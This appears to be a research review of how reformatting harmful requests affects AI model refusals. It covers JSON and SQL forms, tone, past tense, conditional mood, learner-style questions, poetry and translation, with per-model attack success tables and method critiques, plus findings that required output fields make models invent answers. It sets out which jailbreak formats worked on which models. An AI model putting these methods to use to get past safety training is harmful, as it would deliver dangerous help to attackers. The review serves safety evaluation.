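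*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) isolates the effect of a much simpler answer format, a single letter. It tests two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Adding a sentence that introduced the question as multiple-choice left the models' tendency to refuse largely intact. An instruction to reply with one letter almost removed it, and on Llama-3.1-8B it made no difference whether the instruction came from the user or from the developer's settings. An instruction about answer format can therefore suppress refusal even when the question stays the same. However, the paper measured refusal only indirectly and did not assess harm, and a single letter gives an attacker far less than a page of pseudocode would.

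## Data formats and query languages

Data formats and query languages break up the sentence of a request, so the model has to infer what the user wants. A numbered list or a one-line function call keeps most of the words in their original order. In tests on models from 2024, data formats and query languages both sharply raised the attack success rate (ASR) for most of the models. But on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, harmful requests written as database queries succeeded about five times as often as the same requests written as data records.

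### A record to fill in and a query to answer

A data format is a set of rules for writing information down so that programs can store and exchange it. JSON, one of the most common, arranges information in named fields. In JSON, the request for a bread recipe can become a form to fill in:

```
{
  "dish": "white bread",
  "ingredients": [{"name": "text", "grams": "number"}],
  "steps": ["text"],
  "baking_minutes": "number"
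}
```

The form names a dish and the kind of information that belongs in each field. To complete it, a model has to write the recipe's ingredients, quantities and steps.

A query language is a language for retrieving information from a database. In SQL, the usual choice for databases made of tables, the same request might read:

```
SELECT ingredient, grams, baking_minutes
FROM recipes
WHERE dish = 'white bread';
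```

The query refers to a table of recipes that a chatbot doesn't have. To answer, the chatbot has to act as the database and write the rows from what it learned in training.

The form and the query both replace the original sentence, whereas a bulleted list would keep it. The form describes what an answer should look like and contains no command. The query contains a command, SELECT, and treats the answer as stored information that only needs looking up.

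### The StructTransform test

*StructTransform* (Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 159 requests from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests in seven categories, from cybercrime to harassment. DeepSeek V3, chosen partly because it seldom refused such work, rewrote each request in JSON or SQL by following instructions and a few examples. Each rewritten request got up to ten attempts, with a new version each time, while the plain request got one. The target models ran at temperature 0, the least random setting.

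A classifier trained for HarmBench labeled whether each answer was harmful and relevant to the original request, and a separate guard model, WildGuard, labeled whether it was a refusal. The attack success rate (ASR) is calculated over requests and the refusal rate over individual prompts, so the two need not add up to 100%. Two people also reviewed 100 randomly chosen answers, and Yoosuf and colleagues report significant agreement with the classifier. They presented a peer-reviewed version of the paper at ESORICS, a computer security conference, in September 2025.

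The table gives both rates in percent.

| Model (all from 2024) | ASR, plain | ASR, JSON | ASR, SQL | Refused, plain | Refused, JSON | Refused, SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.6 | 83.7 | 86.8 | 79.2 | 13.1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 7.5 | 78.6 | 76.7 | 92.5 | 19.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 62.3 | 96.2 | 88.7 | 39.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6 | 17.0 | 88.7 | 99.4 | 81.0 | 7.9 |

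For JSON on Llama-3.2-3B, the paper's text gives 86.5% but its table gives 83.7%. The table is more likely to be right, because 83.7% corresponds to 133 of the 159 requests and 86.5% does not correspond to any whole number of them.

SQL had a format effect of about 69 points on both Llama models and about 88 points on GPT-4o and Claude. JSON's effect ranged from 71 points on Llama-3.2-90B to 16 on Claude. On the two Llama models, the effects of JSON and SQL differed by 3.1 and 1.9 points, well within the margins of error of 8 and 9 points for separate samples. SQL's effect was larger than JSON's by 33.9 points on GPT-4o and 71.7 on Claude, each with a margin of error of about 8 points. Claude gave harmful answers to 27 of the 159 requests when they were formatted as JSON and to 141 when they were formatted as SQL.

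Claude had by far the lowest ASR on the plain requests, with a single harmful answer, but under SQL its ASR was at least as high as those of the two Llama models.

### Refusals and useless answers

Claude refused 81.0% of the JSON prompts, so its low attack success rate in that format is mainly due to its safety training. It refused only 7.9% of the SQL prompts. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, which refused 39.6% of the JSON prompts and 1.2% of the SQL prompts.

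Llama-3.2-90B refused SQL prompts less often than JSON prompts, but its ASR was no higher with SQL, and successful attacks took 4.3 attempts on average, compared with 1.7 for JSON. Yoosuf and colleagues found that it sometimes answered SQL prompts with an endless row of hyphens, which they attribute to a lack of capability. Database programs often print a line of hyphens under the column headings, so the model may have begun such a line and got stuck in a loop. Some of the SQL attacks therefore failed because the model didn't produce an answer. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 10 points higher on SQL.

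Claude, too, probably gave many useless answers. If testing stopped at the first success for each request, the 141 successful requests took about 395 prompts (2.8 each on average) and the 18 failed requests took 180. About a quarter of these 575 prompts would then have succeeded. Since Claude refused 7.9%, about two-thirds of its answers would have been neither refusals nor classified as harmful. These may have been rows with no useful content, refusals that WildGuard missed, or harmful answers that the classifier missed. The last is plausible because the same classifier found fewer than half of the harmful answers when Xie and colleagues tested it on other requests.

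### Six formats on Claude

Yoosuf and colleagues then asked Claude to propose 15 more formats and rank them by how well they could carry a request. They tested the top four on Claude. Three were data formats: YAML, which relies on indentation; XML, which marks fields with tags; and Protobuf, which is used for messages between programs. The fourth was Cypher, a query language for databases that store networks of linked items.

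| Format | Type | ASR (%) | Prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Query language | 88.7 | 7.9 |
| Cypher | Query language | 82.4 | 20.0 |
| Protobuf | Data format | 27.7 | 57.2 |
| JSON | Data format | 17.0 | 81.0 |
| XML | Data format | 14.5 | 80.8 |
| YAML | Data format | 12.6 | 56.7 |

The least successful query language scored almost 55 points above the most successful data format, with a margin of error of about 9 points. This makes it less likely that SQL succeeded because of something specific to SQL. However, the gap was found with only six formats on one model, and the table above shows no sign of it on the two Llama models.

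YAML had the lowest ASR of the six, but Claude refused YAML prompts much less often than XML prompts. Many of its answers to YAML prompts must have been neither refusals nor harmful, which suggests that the conversion often produced something that Claude couldn't or didn't turn into a useful answer. The low ASR is therefore not evidence that Claude's safety training worked best on YAML.

### Had safety training already covered JSON?

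Yoosuf and colleagues suggest that Claude and GPT-4o resisted attacks written in JSON because earlier collections of attacks included that format, so developers could train their models to refuse them. Those collections didn't include SQL, and on this view the training didn't carry over to it. They conclude that developers would have to add each format to safety training separately.

The explanation fits the main table. The refusal rate for JSON ranges from 13% to 81% across models, as it would if developers had covered the format to different degrees. The refusal rate for SQL is below 8% for all four models. But the argument is based on published collections of attacks, not on the data Anthropic or OpenAI used in training.

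Yoosuf and colleagues ran a stricter test, using formats that no developer could have covered in safety training. They had Claude and GPT-4o each invent a new syntax, then wrote the 159 requests in both. Claude refused 83.8% of the prompts in one syntax and 72.0% in the other, and the ASRs were 9.4% and 23.3%. The prompts were not simply unreadable, because the same two syntaxes reached ASRs of 71.1% and 85.5% on Llama-3.2-90B. Claude's safety training therefore carried over to formats it could not have included, which contradicts the simple explanation that safety training works only on the formats it included.

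One weakness of the test is that Claude could have reacted to the explanation of the invented syntax as well as to the request. The prompt had to include this explanation, which took more than 800 tokens, whereas prompts in SQL or JSON don't need one. A long set of rules followed by a strange request may look suspicious in itself.

The explanation could still hold in a modified form, in which training a model to refuse harmful JSON carries over to similar formats, such as YAML and XML, but not to queries, which work differently. Yoosuf and colleagues similarly describe training as transferring poorly between distant syntaxes. But they do not measure distance, so almost any ranking of formats could be made to fit. A direct test would train two copies of one open model in the same way, except that only one would learn to refuse harmful JSON, and compare them on JSON, YAML and SQL.

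### What the conversion may have changed

The way DeepSeek rewrote the requests could also explain part of the contrast. A sentence such as "explain how to bake white bread" does not specify which columns a query should select or which conditions it should set, so the converting model has to add them. Yoosuf and colleagues note that SQL lends itself to further constraints and suggest that these weaken safety training by drawing the model into following instructions. If the SQL versions asked for more detail than the JSON versions, or used milder words, the two sets of requests differed in content as well as syntax.

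The classifier offers some protection against conversions that changed the request, since an answer counted only if it was relevant to the original request. A conversion that made the request harmless would have lowered the ASR. But the classifier wouldn't catch a conversion that kept the subject and made the request more specific or less alarming.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, used a tighter procedure, but tested rewordings and translations, not data formats or query languages. They wrote every version in advance, sent identical text to all five models and had a judge check that each version kept its original intent. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, excluding the versions that failed this check lowered the share of requests with at least one harmful answer only slightly, from 27.8% to 25.9%. Changes of meaning therefore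 had little effect on that result, but most of the versions came from machine translation, which leaves less room for adding material than having a model write a database query.

Content filters may also have affected the results. Yoosuf and colleagues reached the larger models through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to other companies' systems. OpenRouter, the hosting company and the model's developer can each screen for unsafe content, and OpenRouter does not make clear which filters are active. A filter that recognised harmful phrases inside JSON fields but missed them in a query would produce the same contrast as uneven safety training. The rates therefore measure the combined effect of each model and any active filters.

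### One try against ten

Converted requests were given extra attempts, which inflates every format effect in the table. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, the ten-try rates for Claude would correspond to 1.8% per try for JSON and 19.6% for SQL. The real chances must vary a good deal, with some requests succeeding quickly and others hardly ever. Successes came after an average of 2.7 tries for JSON and 2.8 for SQL, compared with the 5.3 and 3.8 expected if the chances were equal.

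Sending the plain request ten times would not have corrected the imbalance, since the target models ran at temperature 0. Zhou and colleagues sent each of 370 plain requests five times to both GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at that temperature. The wording of the answers often changed, but no request went from a safe answer to a harmful one. In StructTransform the advantage came from using ten different conversions. The right comparison would use ten different rewordings in ordinary sentences, but nobody ran it.

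Zhou and colleagues' results give a rough idea of what such a baseline might gain. When they added four rewritten versions to the plain request, another 5.4% to 13.0% of requests received at least one harmful answer, depending on the model. That gain is far smaller than SQL's 88 points on Claude or GPT-4o, even allowing for the use of ten versions rather than Zhou and colleagues' five. But extra tries could account for most of JSON's 16-point gain on Claude, so it is unclear whether JSON made Claude any more likely to give a harmful answer on a given try.

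The number of tries matters less when comparing JSON with SQL, because both formats had a limit of ten. Even so, ten tries can turn a moderate difference per try into a larger overall difference.

Combining a data format or query with other kinds of reformatting usually raised the ASR further, but not for SQL on GPT-4o. The only direct comparison of one try with ten used a JSON-based combination on Claude. The ASR after ten tries was 93.7%, which Yoosuf and colleagues describe as an increase of 13.73%. If that increase is relative, the only reading that gives a whole number of successful requests, the ASR after one try was about 82%. High rates in this setting therefore did not depend on many attempts, though the same may not be true of plain SQL.

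### A second study of queries

In *Making Them a Malicious Database*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) rewrote requests from AdvBench as queries in nine styles, including SQL, web addresses and several programming languages. They tested 13 models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. For each of six models, the table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of the style that worked best on that model, and the ASR when a request counted as a success if any style worked.

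| Model | Best single style (%) | Any style (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.2 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 96.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 | 88.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.8 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.6 | 95.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95.6 | 99.6 |

These rates show that query-like prompts succeeded on many models of that generation. They do not measure the effect of the format, because the comparison is with five other attacks rather than with plain requests. The prompts also placed the query in an educational setting and usually added worked examples, either of which alone could have raised the rates.

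Average harmfulness varied little between styles on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek, but on Llama-3.1-70B it was noticeably lower for SQL and web addresses, which the model refused more often. The best style on that model still reached 76.3%. These results don't contradict StructTransform, which compared SQL with JSON and used different Llama models, but they mean that query languages have no general advantage over other kinds of formal syntax.

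The two teams also explain their results in opposite ways. Zou and colleagues suggest that Llama refused SQL prompts because SQL resembles ordinary language, so existing safety training still applied. Yoosuf and colleagues suggest that SQL prompts drew harmful answers because SQL is far from what safety training had covered. SQL has English keywords such as "select", "from" and "where", but it also has strict formal syntax. Both teams proposed their explanations after seeing the results, and neither measured how similar the formats are.

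### Newer models and required answer formats

Research from 2026 has focused more on structured answers and the structured material around a request. None of the studies below repeats the comparison of JSON and SQL requests, so the figures of 17.0% and 88.7% describe only Claude 3.5 Sonnet as of October 2024 and can't be used to predict how a current Claude model would respond.

The clearest of the newer tests involves no harmful requests. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) showed 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. The models had no way to know. Only the required answer format changed: prose, JSON with an option for insufficient evidence, or JSON with required fields and no such option. The table gives the share of answers with an invented reaction for the four commercial models, based on 40 trials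 per cell, or 53 for Opus in the two JSON formats.

| Model | Prose (%) | JSON with a way out (%) | JSON, required fields (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 made something up only when the format left no way to answer honestly, and then it did so every time. Haiku refused to fill in the required fields in all 40 trials and explained why in prose, as did Opus in 39 of 53. Sonnet invented reactions in every format, so the format can't be the main cause. All nine small open models made up answers 100% of the time when the fields were required, but most did so nearly as often in prose.

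In a second set of trials, the models read a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. Whether GPT-5.5 invented details depended on the field. It invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials because that field accepted only fixed values, but it never invented a quotation because it could write in the text field that none was available. None of the three Claude models invented anything about the customer, even though Sonnet had readily described the mood of an unseen crowd.

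A model needs a place in the output format to refuse a harmful request, just as it needs one to admit ignorance. If the format allows only fixed choices and none of them is a refusal, the model must break the format or comply. Required fields could therefore plausibly suppress refusals on current models too. However, Usman measured invented answers, not harmful ones, and a format may override a model's safety training less easily than its habit of admitting ignorance.

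It also matters whether the prompt merely requests a format or the provider enforces it. In StructTransform, Claude could ignore the JSON and refuse in ordinary prose, as it usually did. *ExtractBench* (2026) describes the structured-output modes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer, in which the provider turns the developer's schema into a grammar and the model can choose only words or symbols that the grammar permits at each step. Unless the schema has a field for refusals, the model cannot refuse in prose, and a test that detects refusals by their wording would find none, whatever the safety training. Anyone who reports an ASR for JSON therefore needs to say whether the schema was part of the prompt or the provider enforced it.

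Letting a model answer "insufficient evidence" may not stop it from inventing an answer. Usman allowed that value when enforcing the format on five small open models, and they still invented a reaction in every trial. Four of these models already invented reactions in at least 92% of prose answers and the fifth in 82%, so enforcing the format could not have raised the rate much.

*When Choices Become Risks* (2026) studies another restricted answer format, multiple choice. It puts harmful requests into seven formats, ranging from an open question to a forced choice followed by an explanation and a procedure. The later formats also give firmer instructions and ask for more detail, so the paper presents its results as evidence that structured rewriting can change safety behaviour but does not claim to isolate the cause.

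Reformatting can also change only the material around the request and the answer. AI agents, models that act through other software, receive descriptions of the tools they may use, often in a format like JSON. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) compares such descriptions with the same content written as flat text. It tracks a pattern in the model's internal activity that normally accompanies refusal. With flat text, harmful requests produced much more of this pattern than harmless ones, but the gap was much smaller with formatted descriptions. These internal signals, measured at the start of an answer, are only indirect evidence of what an agent would go on to do. Still, the result suggests that an agent's safety can depend on formatting that neither the user nor an attacker wrote.

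## Rewording, questions and verse

A request can change form without leaving ordinary language. The bread request might become a question ("How do you bake white bread?"), pick up slang or technical vocabulary, or rhyme:

```
Tell me, before I go to bed,
how long to knead and bake white bread.
```

Ordinary users reword requests without meaning to test anything. Reworded prompts are harder to study than lists or data records, because new wording can slightly change what is being requested. "How do you bake white bread?" invites a general explanation, while the plain request calls for quantities and baking times. When a model answers the reworded version of a harmful request, its safety training may have failed, or the new request may be milder. Published format effects range from a drop of 13 points to a rise of 98, and few of the studies can show how much of a rise comes from a change of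 meaning.

### The same 440 requests in other words

SORRY-Bench (ICLR 2025) covers 44 categories of harm with ten requests each. To save computing time, Xie and colleagues tested only some of their 56 models on the 20 rewritten versions. The table gives the ASR on the plain requests for eight models from 2023 and 2024, then the format effect of seven rewrites in percentage points. The last two columns cover persuasion techniques, one using a reasoned argument for answering and the other a false account of who is asking or why.

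| Model | Plain (%) | Question | Slang | Misspellings | Technical terms | Role-play | Logical appeal | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | +2 | +12 | +5 | +19 | +5 | +60 | +65 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | −1 | +3 | 0 | +15 | +4 | +52 | +64 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22 | +2 | +5 | +8 | +10 | −4 | +38 | +29 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35 | −1 | +9 | +1 | +10 | +8 | +43 | +45 |
| Gemma-7B | 18 | −1 | −4 | +12 | +17 | 0 | +67 | +66 |
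| Vicuna-7B | 35 | −8 | −4 | −2 | +13 | +19 | +38 | +42 |
| Mistral-7B | 67 | −13 | −11 | +2 | +16 | +30 | +13 | +22 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68 | −11 | 0 | +1 | +8 | +28 | +11 | +23 |

Of these writing styles, only technical terms raised the ASR on every model. Phrasing the request as a question made almost no difference on five models and lowered the ASR on the other three by more than the margin of error, which was about 6 points. Slang raised the ASR on GPT-4o and lowered it on Mistral-7B.

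The ranking of formats can depend heavily on the model, as it does for role-play and persuasion. On Mistral-7B, role-play raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 30 points, to 97%, and a logical appeal raised it by 13. On GPT-4o, role-play raised it by 5 points and a logical appeal by 60. Mistral's high baseline cannot explain the reversal, because the logical appeal left the ASR below the level that role-play reached.

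The persuasion columns need the most caution. Some of the empty bulleted answers described earlier came from persuasion prompts, and a judge that counted them as fulfilling the request would inflate the scores in these columns. Persuasion prompts also add an argument for answering, and this extra content can shift the topic from doing something to discussing it. A tester could control for this by attaching an equally long but irrelevant argument to the same request and having people compare the answers with what the plain request asked for.

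Persuasion works far less often on recent Claude models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that a single persuasive prompt succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as a success only if four of five judges called the answer harmful. These rates can't be compared directly with those from SORRY-Bench, because the study used different requests and a stricter judging rule. Still, the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is a reason not to assume that each release resists a given wording better than the last.

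### Tone and short phrases

One way to hold a request constant is to keep its wording and add text around it. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) did this by inserting each harmful request into fixed templates for 11 tones, such as fearful, polite and threatening. They also had GPT-4.1 rewrite each request in each tone. Sixteen models answered the prompts, and GPT-4.1 labelled each answer ethical or unethical.

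On 200 requests from HarmBench, the average ASR over the 16 models was 10.4% for the original wording, 19.8% for the templates and 36.1% for the rewrites. On Llama-3.3-70B the rates were 10.5%, 23.5% and 63.0%, so most of the increase on that model came when the request itself could be reworded. On Llama-3.2-3B the template alone raised the rate from 7.0% to 62.0%, so a change in the request's meaning can't be the main cause there.

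The figures also overstate the effect of any single tone. A request appears to count as a success if any of the 11 tones worked, while the original wording was tried only once. A separate breakdown by tone gives much lower averages on the same requests, from 2.3% for passive-aggressive wording to 13.8% for curious wording. If both sets of figures are based on the same answers, only the curious, fearful and compassionate tones raised the average ASR, by 2 to 3 points each, and the other eight lowered it.

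Shorter additions had similarly mixed effects. In an informal experiment, an independent tester put nine stock phrases, such as a plea of urgency or advice to take a deep breath, in front of the unchanged SORRY-Bench requests and ran them 16 times on six open models. Only an instruction to answer like an expert raised average compliance by more than chance would explain. It raised the rate by about 18% on the Llama models and 40% on the Qwen models. On OpenAI's two open models, all nine phrases lowered compliance, by between 28% and 41%. These changes are relative to each model's baseline, so a 40% increase would raise a rate of 20% to 28%. One of the tested models also served as the judge, but the results still suggest that innocuous words can noticeably change how often a model refuses, and often make it refuse more.

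### Past tense, and what else changed with it

The best-known example of a small rewording with a large effect is the past tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past, much as "Write a recipe for white bread" might become "How did people bake white bread?" Each request got 20 rewrites, and the attack counted as a success if any of them drew a harmful answer. They repeated the test with questions about the future. The table gives the ASR in percent, with GPT-4 as the judge.

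| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |

Extra tries account for only part of the increase. On GPT-4o, a single past-tense rewrite succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 1% for the direct request. The measured rate also depends on the judge. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the past-tense rate was 25% with Llama-3 70B as the judge and 53% with another judge.

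The future-tense versions are a partial control, because they also turned commands into questions and were also written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4o they produced a 60-point increase, compared with 87 points for the past tense, so most of the effect there did not depend on the past tense. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet they produced an increase of only 5 points, compared with 53, which suggests that the past tense itself made most of the difference.

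Neither version preserves the request exactly. A command to write a tutorial asks for a usable document, while a history lesson can answer a question about what people used to do. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw this with OpenAI's o1 models, where many answers were counted as harmful even though they gave generic information or described how to write an article instead of writing it. They also found that the method worked less well on highly specific requests, which are harder to turn into a general question without losing what was originally asked for. A control would ask for the same document in both tenses and score every answer on how well it serves the original request.

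*PAST2HARM* (2026) tested past-tense requests on newer models that handle images as well as text. Mechanically putting the verbs in the past tense raised the attack success rate much less than letting a language model freely rewrite the request in the past tense. Some of the free rewrite's effect must therefore come from something other than tense.

*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest later test of grammar. It wrote the same kind of harmful requests in eight grammatical forms, including the original command, and gave 16 open models ten tries at each. The conditional, an "if" form, was the most successful on every model. It raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer by 15 percentage points on Tulu-3 70B and 71 on Apertus 8B, the smallest and largest increases. This comparison is fairer than the one from 2024 because every form got the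 same number of tries.

Klerings and colleagues also rewrote 100 harmless requests that sound harmful, which can show whether a form weakens refusal in general. The table shows the results for Gemma-2 2B, a small model from 2024, with one answer per request.

| Form | Harmful requests answered (of 100) | Harmless requests answered (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 75 |
| Statement | 2 | 70 |
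| Question in the passive | 10 | 92 |
| Question in the present | 11 | 84 |
| Question in the future | 12 | 84 |
| Question in the past | 17 | 83 |
| Noun phrase | 21 | 87 |
| Conditional | 24 | 92 |

Putting the question in the past tense instead of the present adds 6 points, which is within the margin of error of about 10 points for separate samples. On this model, turning a command into a question accounts for most of the past-tense effect. The SORRY-Bench results for questions differ, with effects between −13 and +2 points, but those models already answered 16% to 68% of the commands, while Gemma-2 2B answered none.

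Compared with the command, the conditional removed a net 24 of 100 correct refusals of harmful requests and 17 of 25 mistaken refusals of harmless ones. It thus made the model less inclined to refuse sensitive topics generally, including those it should have answered. An evaluation with only harmful requests would have missed the drop in mistaken refusals.

Llama-3.3-70B wrote the variants, and Klerings and colleagues inspected samples of each form for correct language. That is a weaker check than testing whether each version is still a request for the same thing. A noun phrase such as "instructions for baking white bread" preserves the request, but a conditional can turn it into a question about consequences. People should therefore compare the two versions before attributing the full gap to grammar.

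### Questions from a curious learner

Recasting requests as a student's questions has the largest effects. For a request about bread, the prompt might ask what the dough consists of and why it has to rise. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this approach on 22 models with 50 requests from AdvBench in *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking* (Findings of EACL, 2026).

Sixteen of the models answered none of the original requests. Of these, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 98% of the learning questions, GPT-4o 92%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 90% and OpenAI's o3 18%. Mixtral rose from 80% on the original requests to 94%. With only 50 requests, o3's rate has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, much smaller than the 80-point gap between it and Claude.

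These rates come from matching refusal phrases, which suits this format poorly because a learner's question can have a harmless answer. Luo and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 judge five of the models. The resulting rates were 96% each for Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, 86% for DeepSeek V3 and 80% for Qwen3-32B. This gives some support to the main figures, but GPT-5 was told to also count content merely related to the original goal, so general background could still count.

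GPT-4 rated the successful answers of the 12 most susceptible models for practicality, meaning whether they were detailed enough to act on. The average was 1.38 on a scale from 0 to 2. Human raters gave answers from three popular models an average of 1.63. These averages fall between "so-so" and the top rating, so many of the answers evidently went beyond a textbook introduction, but a fair number fell short of the top rating. The ASR therefore overstates how often the models gave complete help.

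Luo and colleagues checked more carefully than most that their rewritten prompts kept the original meaning. They asked the rewriting model whether an answer to the new prompt would serve the original aim, then had people review the prompts. A prompt that passes this test can still ask for more or less detail than the original. The study lacks a baseline that directly requests the same facts as the rewritten prompt. If a model refuses "List the ingredients of white bread and explain why dough rises" but answers when a curious student asks for the same content, the learning style is responsible, whereas if it answers both, the change of content is responsible.

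They also tested harmless variants of the original requests, made by adding a negation or swapping a noun. GPT-4o answered 64% of these variants and 92% of the learning questions with a harmful aim, while Claude answered 74% and 98%. Alarming words apparently triggered more refusals than harmful aims did. The harmless variants were still phrased as commands, so they do not show how the models treat harmless learning questions, which would be the matching control.

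Changing or removing the phrase that introduced the learning questions made little difference. Most of the effect came from the questions themselves, which fits the weak results for stock phrases on SORRY-Bench.

*ADVERSA* (2026) hints that academic wording still matters on 2026 models. Both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a top-rated harmful answer in the first round when one request was presented as graduate research. This shows that such failures occur, but five conversations per model are too few to estimate how often.

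### Verse against prose

Of these changes, verse differs most from the wording of a normal request. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) compared verse with prose on 25 models from nine providers. The researchers took 1,200 requests in 12 categories of harm from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each as a poem with the same purpose. Each model answered both versions of every request once, and a majority of three judge models decided whether each answer was unsafe.

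The average ASR rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse. The table gives the number of models from each provider, their average format effect in percentage points, and the two average rates in percent, each rounded separately to a whole number.

| Provider | Models | Format effect | Verse (%) | Prose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | +62 | 72 | 10 |
| Google | 3 | +57 | 66 | 9 |
| Qwen | 2 | +56 | 62 | 6 |
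| Mistral AI | 3 | +49 | 71 | 22 |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | +46 | 52 | 6 |
| Meta | 2 | +38 | 47 | 8 |
| xAI | 2 | +23 | 35 | 12 |
| OpenAI | 5 | +7 | 9 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 3 | +3 | 5 | 2 |

The provider mattered much more than the type of harm. Across the 12 categories, the effect ranged only from 25 points for sexual content to 45 for privacy. Models with similar results on prose could differ widely on poems. Qwen3-Max answered 2.93% of the prose requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 2.27%, but Qwen3-Max answered 55.44% of the poems and Haiku only 0.60%. Haiku's decline is larger than its margin of error, so the mechanism is not universal, contrary to the paper's title.

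The paper's other headline figure, an ASR of 62%, comes from 20 poems that the team wrote by hand in English and Italian. The paper reports no prose versions of these poems, so we can't tell how much the verse contributed. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20 poems, and GPT-5-nano answered none.

Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models resist verse better, perhaps because they fail to decode the metaphors. In the GPT-5 series, the attack success rate for verse falls from 6.14% for the full model to 1.47% for nano. But among OpenAI's open models, the smaller one has the higher rate, 23.26% for the 20-billion-parameter version compared with 8.94% for the 120-billion one. A control with harmless poems would show whether nano can decode the metaphors.

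The scoring could inflate the rise in unsafe answers. The judges marked an answer unsafe if it contained "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request", even without usable instructions, and a model may go along with a poem more readily than with a blunt command. Bisconti and colleagues checked 600 answers against human labels and report strong agreement, which suggests that the judges applied the rule correctly but not that the answers were useful. They say their rates are probably a lower bound, but they also say that judge models tend to overcount unsafe answers, which would make the rates too high.

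The check on meaning was also loose. The team discarded a poem only if it left the original category of harm, which happened in under 1% of cases. A poem could therefore change the request and still pass if it stayed within the category. Metaphor can also make a specific request more general, and answering the general version does less harm than the category suggests. The best control would be a prose paraphrase by DeepSeek-R1 that keeps the poem's images and vagueness but drops its line breaks and rhythm. If the paraphrase succeeded as often as the poem, the verse itself would not be the cause.

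*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) partly does this by breaking harmful poems down into sound, vocabulary, syntax, structure and meaning. It attributes the harmful answers to an accumulation of odd style and substituted words. Substituting words is also the change most likely to alter the meaning of a request.

### Fewer refusals without more harm

Swapping words can reduce refusals while leaving the amount of harmful content almost unchanged. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tests this on five Qwen3.5 models, using 445 to 623 harmful requests that each model had refused. Substituting certain words lowered the refusal rate on these requests by 8 to 20 points. The share of answers with harmful content rose by at most 2.6 points, and did not rise measurably on the smallest model. On the harmful contrast prompts from the over-refusal benchmark XSTest, the same procedure lowered the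 refusal rate by 16 to 24 points.

These substitutions would look like a sizeable weakness in a study that counted refusals, but almost no weakness in one that scored the answers. The new words may have made the requests milder, or the models may have stopped refusing but still withheld anything dangerous. Either way, a fall in refusals after rewording is weak evidence of harm.

Some evidence points away from lost meaning as the cause. Panda and Rai also had GPT-4.1 turn their emotional rewrites back into neutral language. On the HarmBench requests, the average ASR fell from 36.1% to 11.0%, close to the 10.4% for the original wording. If the emotional rewrites had made the requests permanently milder, the neutral versions should have kept drawing the same answers. GPT-4.1 may have softened some requests when making them neutral, which would also lower the rate, so the result favours tone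 as the cause without proving it. Zhou and colleagues' check, described earlier, found that excluding versions with altered intent barely changed the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though their rewordings were much less drastic than poems or learning questions.

A conclusive test would compare each reformatted prompt with a neutral paraphrase from the same rewriting model, so that whatever the model tends to add or lose affects both versions. Readers who have not seen the original would write down what each version asks for, and the tester would drop pairs whose descriptions differ. The judge would score both answers against the original request, without seeing which wording produced each one.

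## Translation and encoding

A bulleted list or a poem leaves the request in familiar words. A translation replaces every word, and an encoding replaces the letters with other symbols according to a fixed rule. In both cases the model has to recover the request before it can refuse or answer it, which makes the results hard to interpret. In published tests, these formats have lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by as much as 68 points and raised it by as much as 60.

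### Unread, answered or refused

A model that receives a harmful request in Yoruba may not understand it and may reply with something irrelevant. It may understand the request but answer because it doesn't recognise the harm. Or it may understand the request and refuse. An irrelevant reply lowers the attack success rate (ASR) as much as a refusal does.

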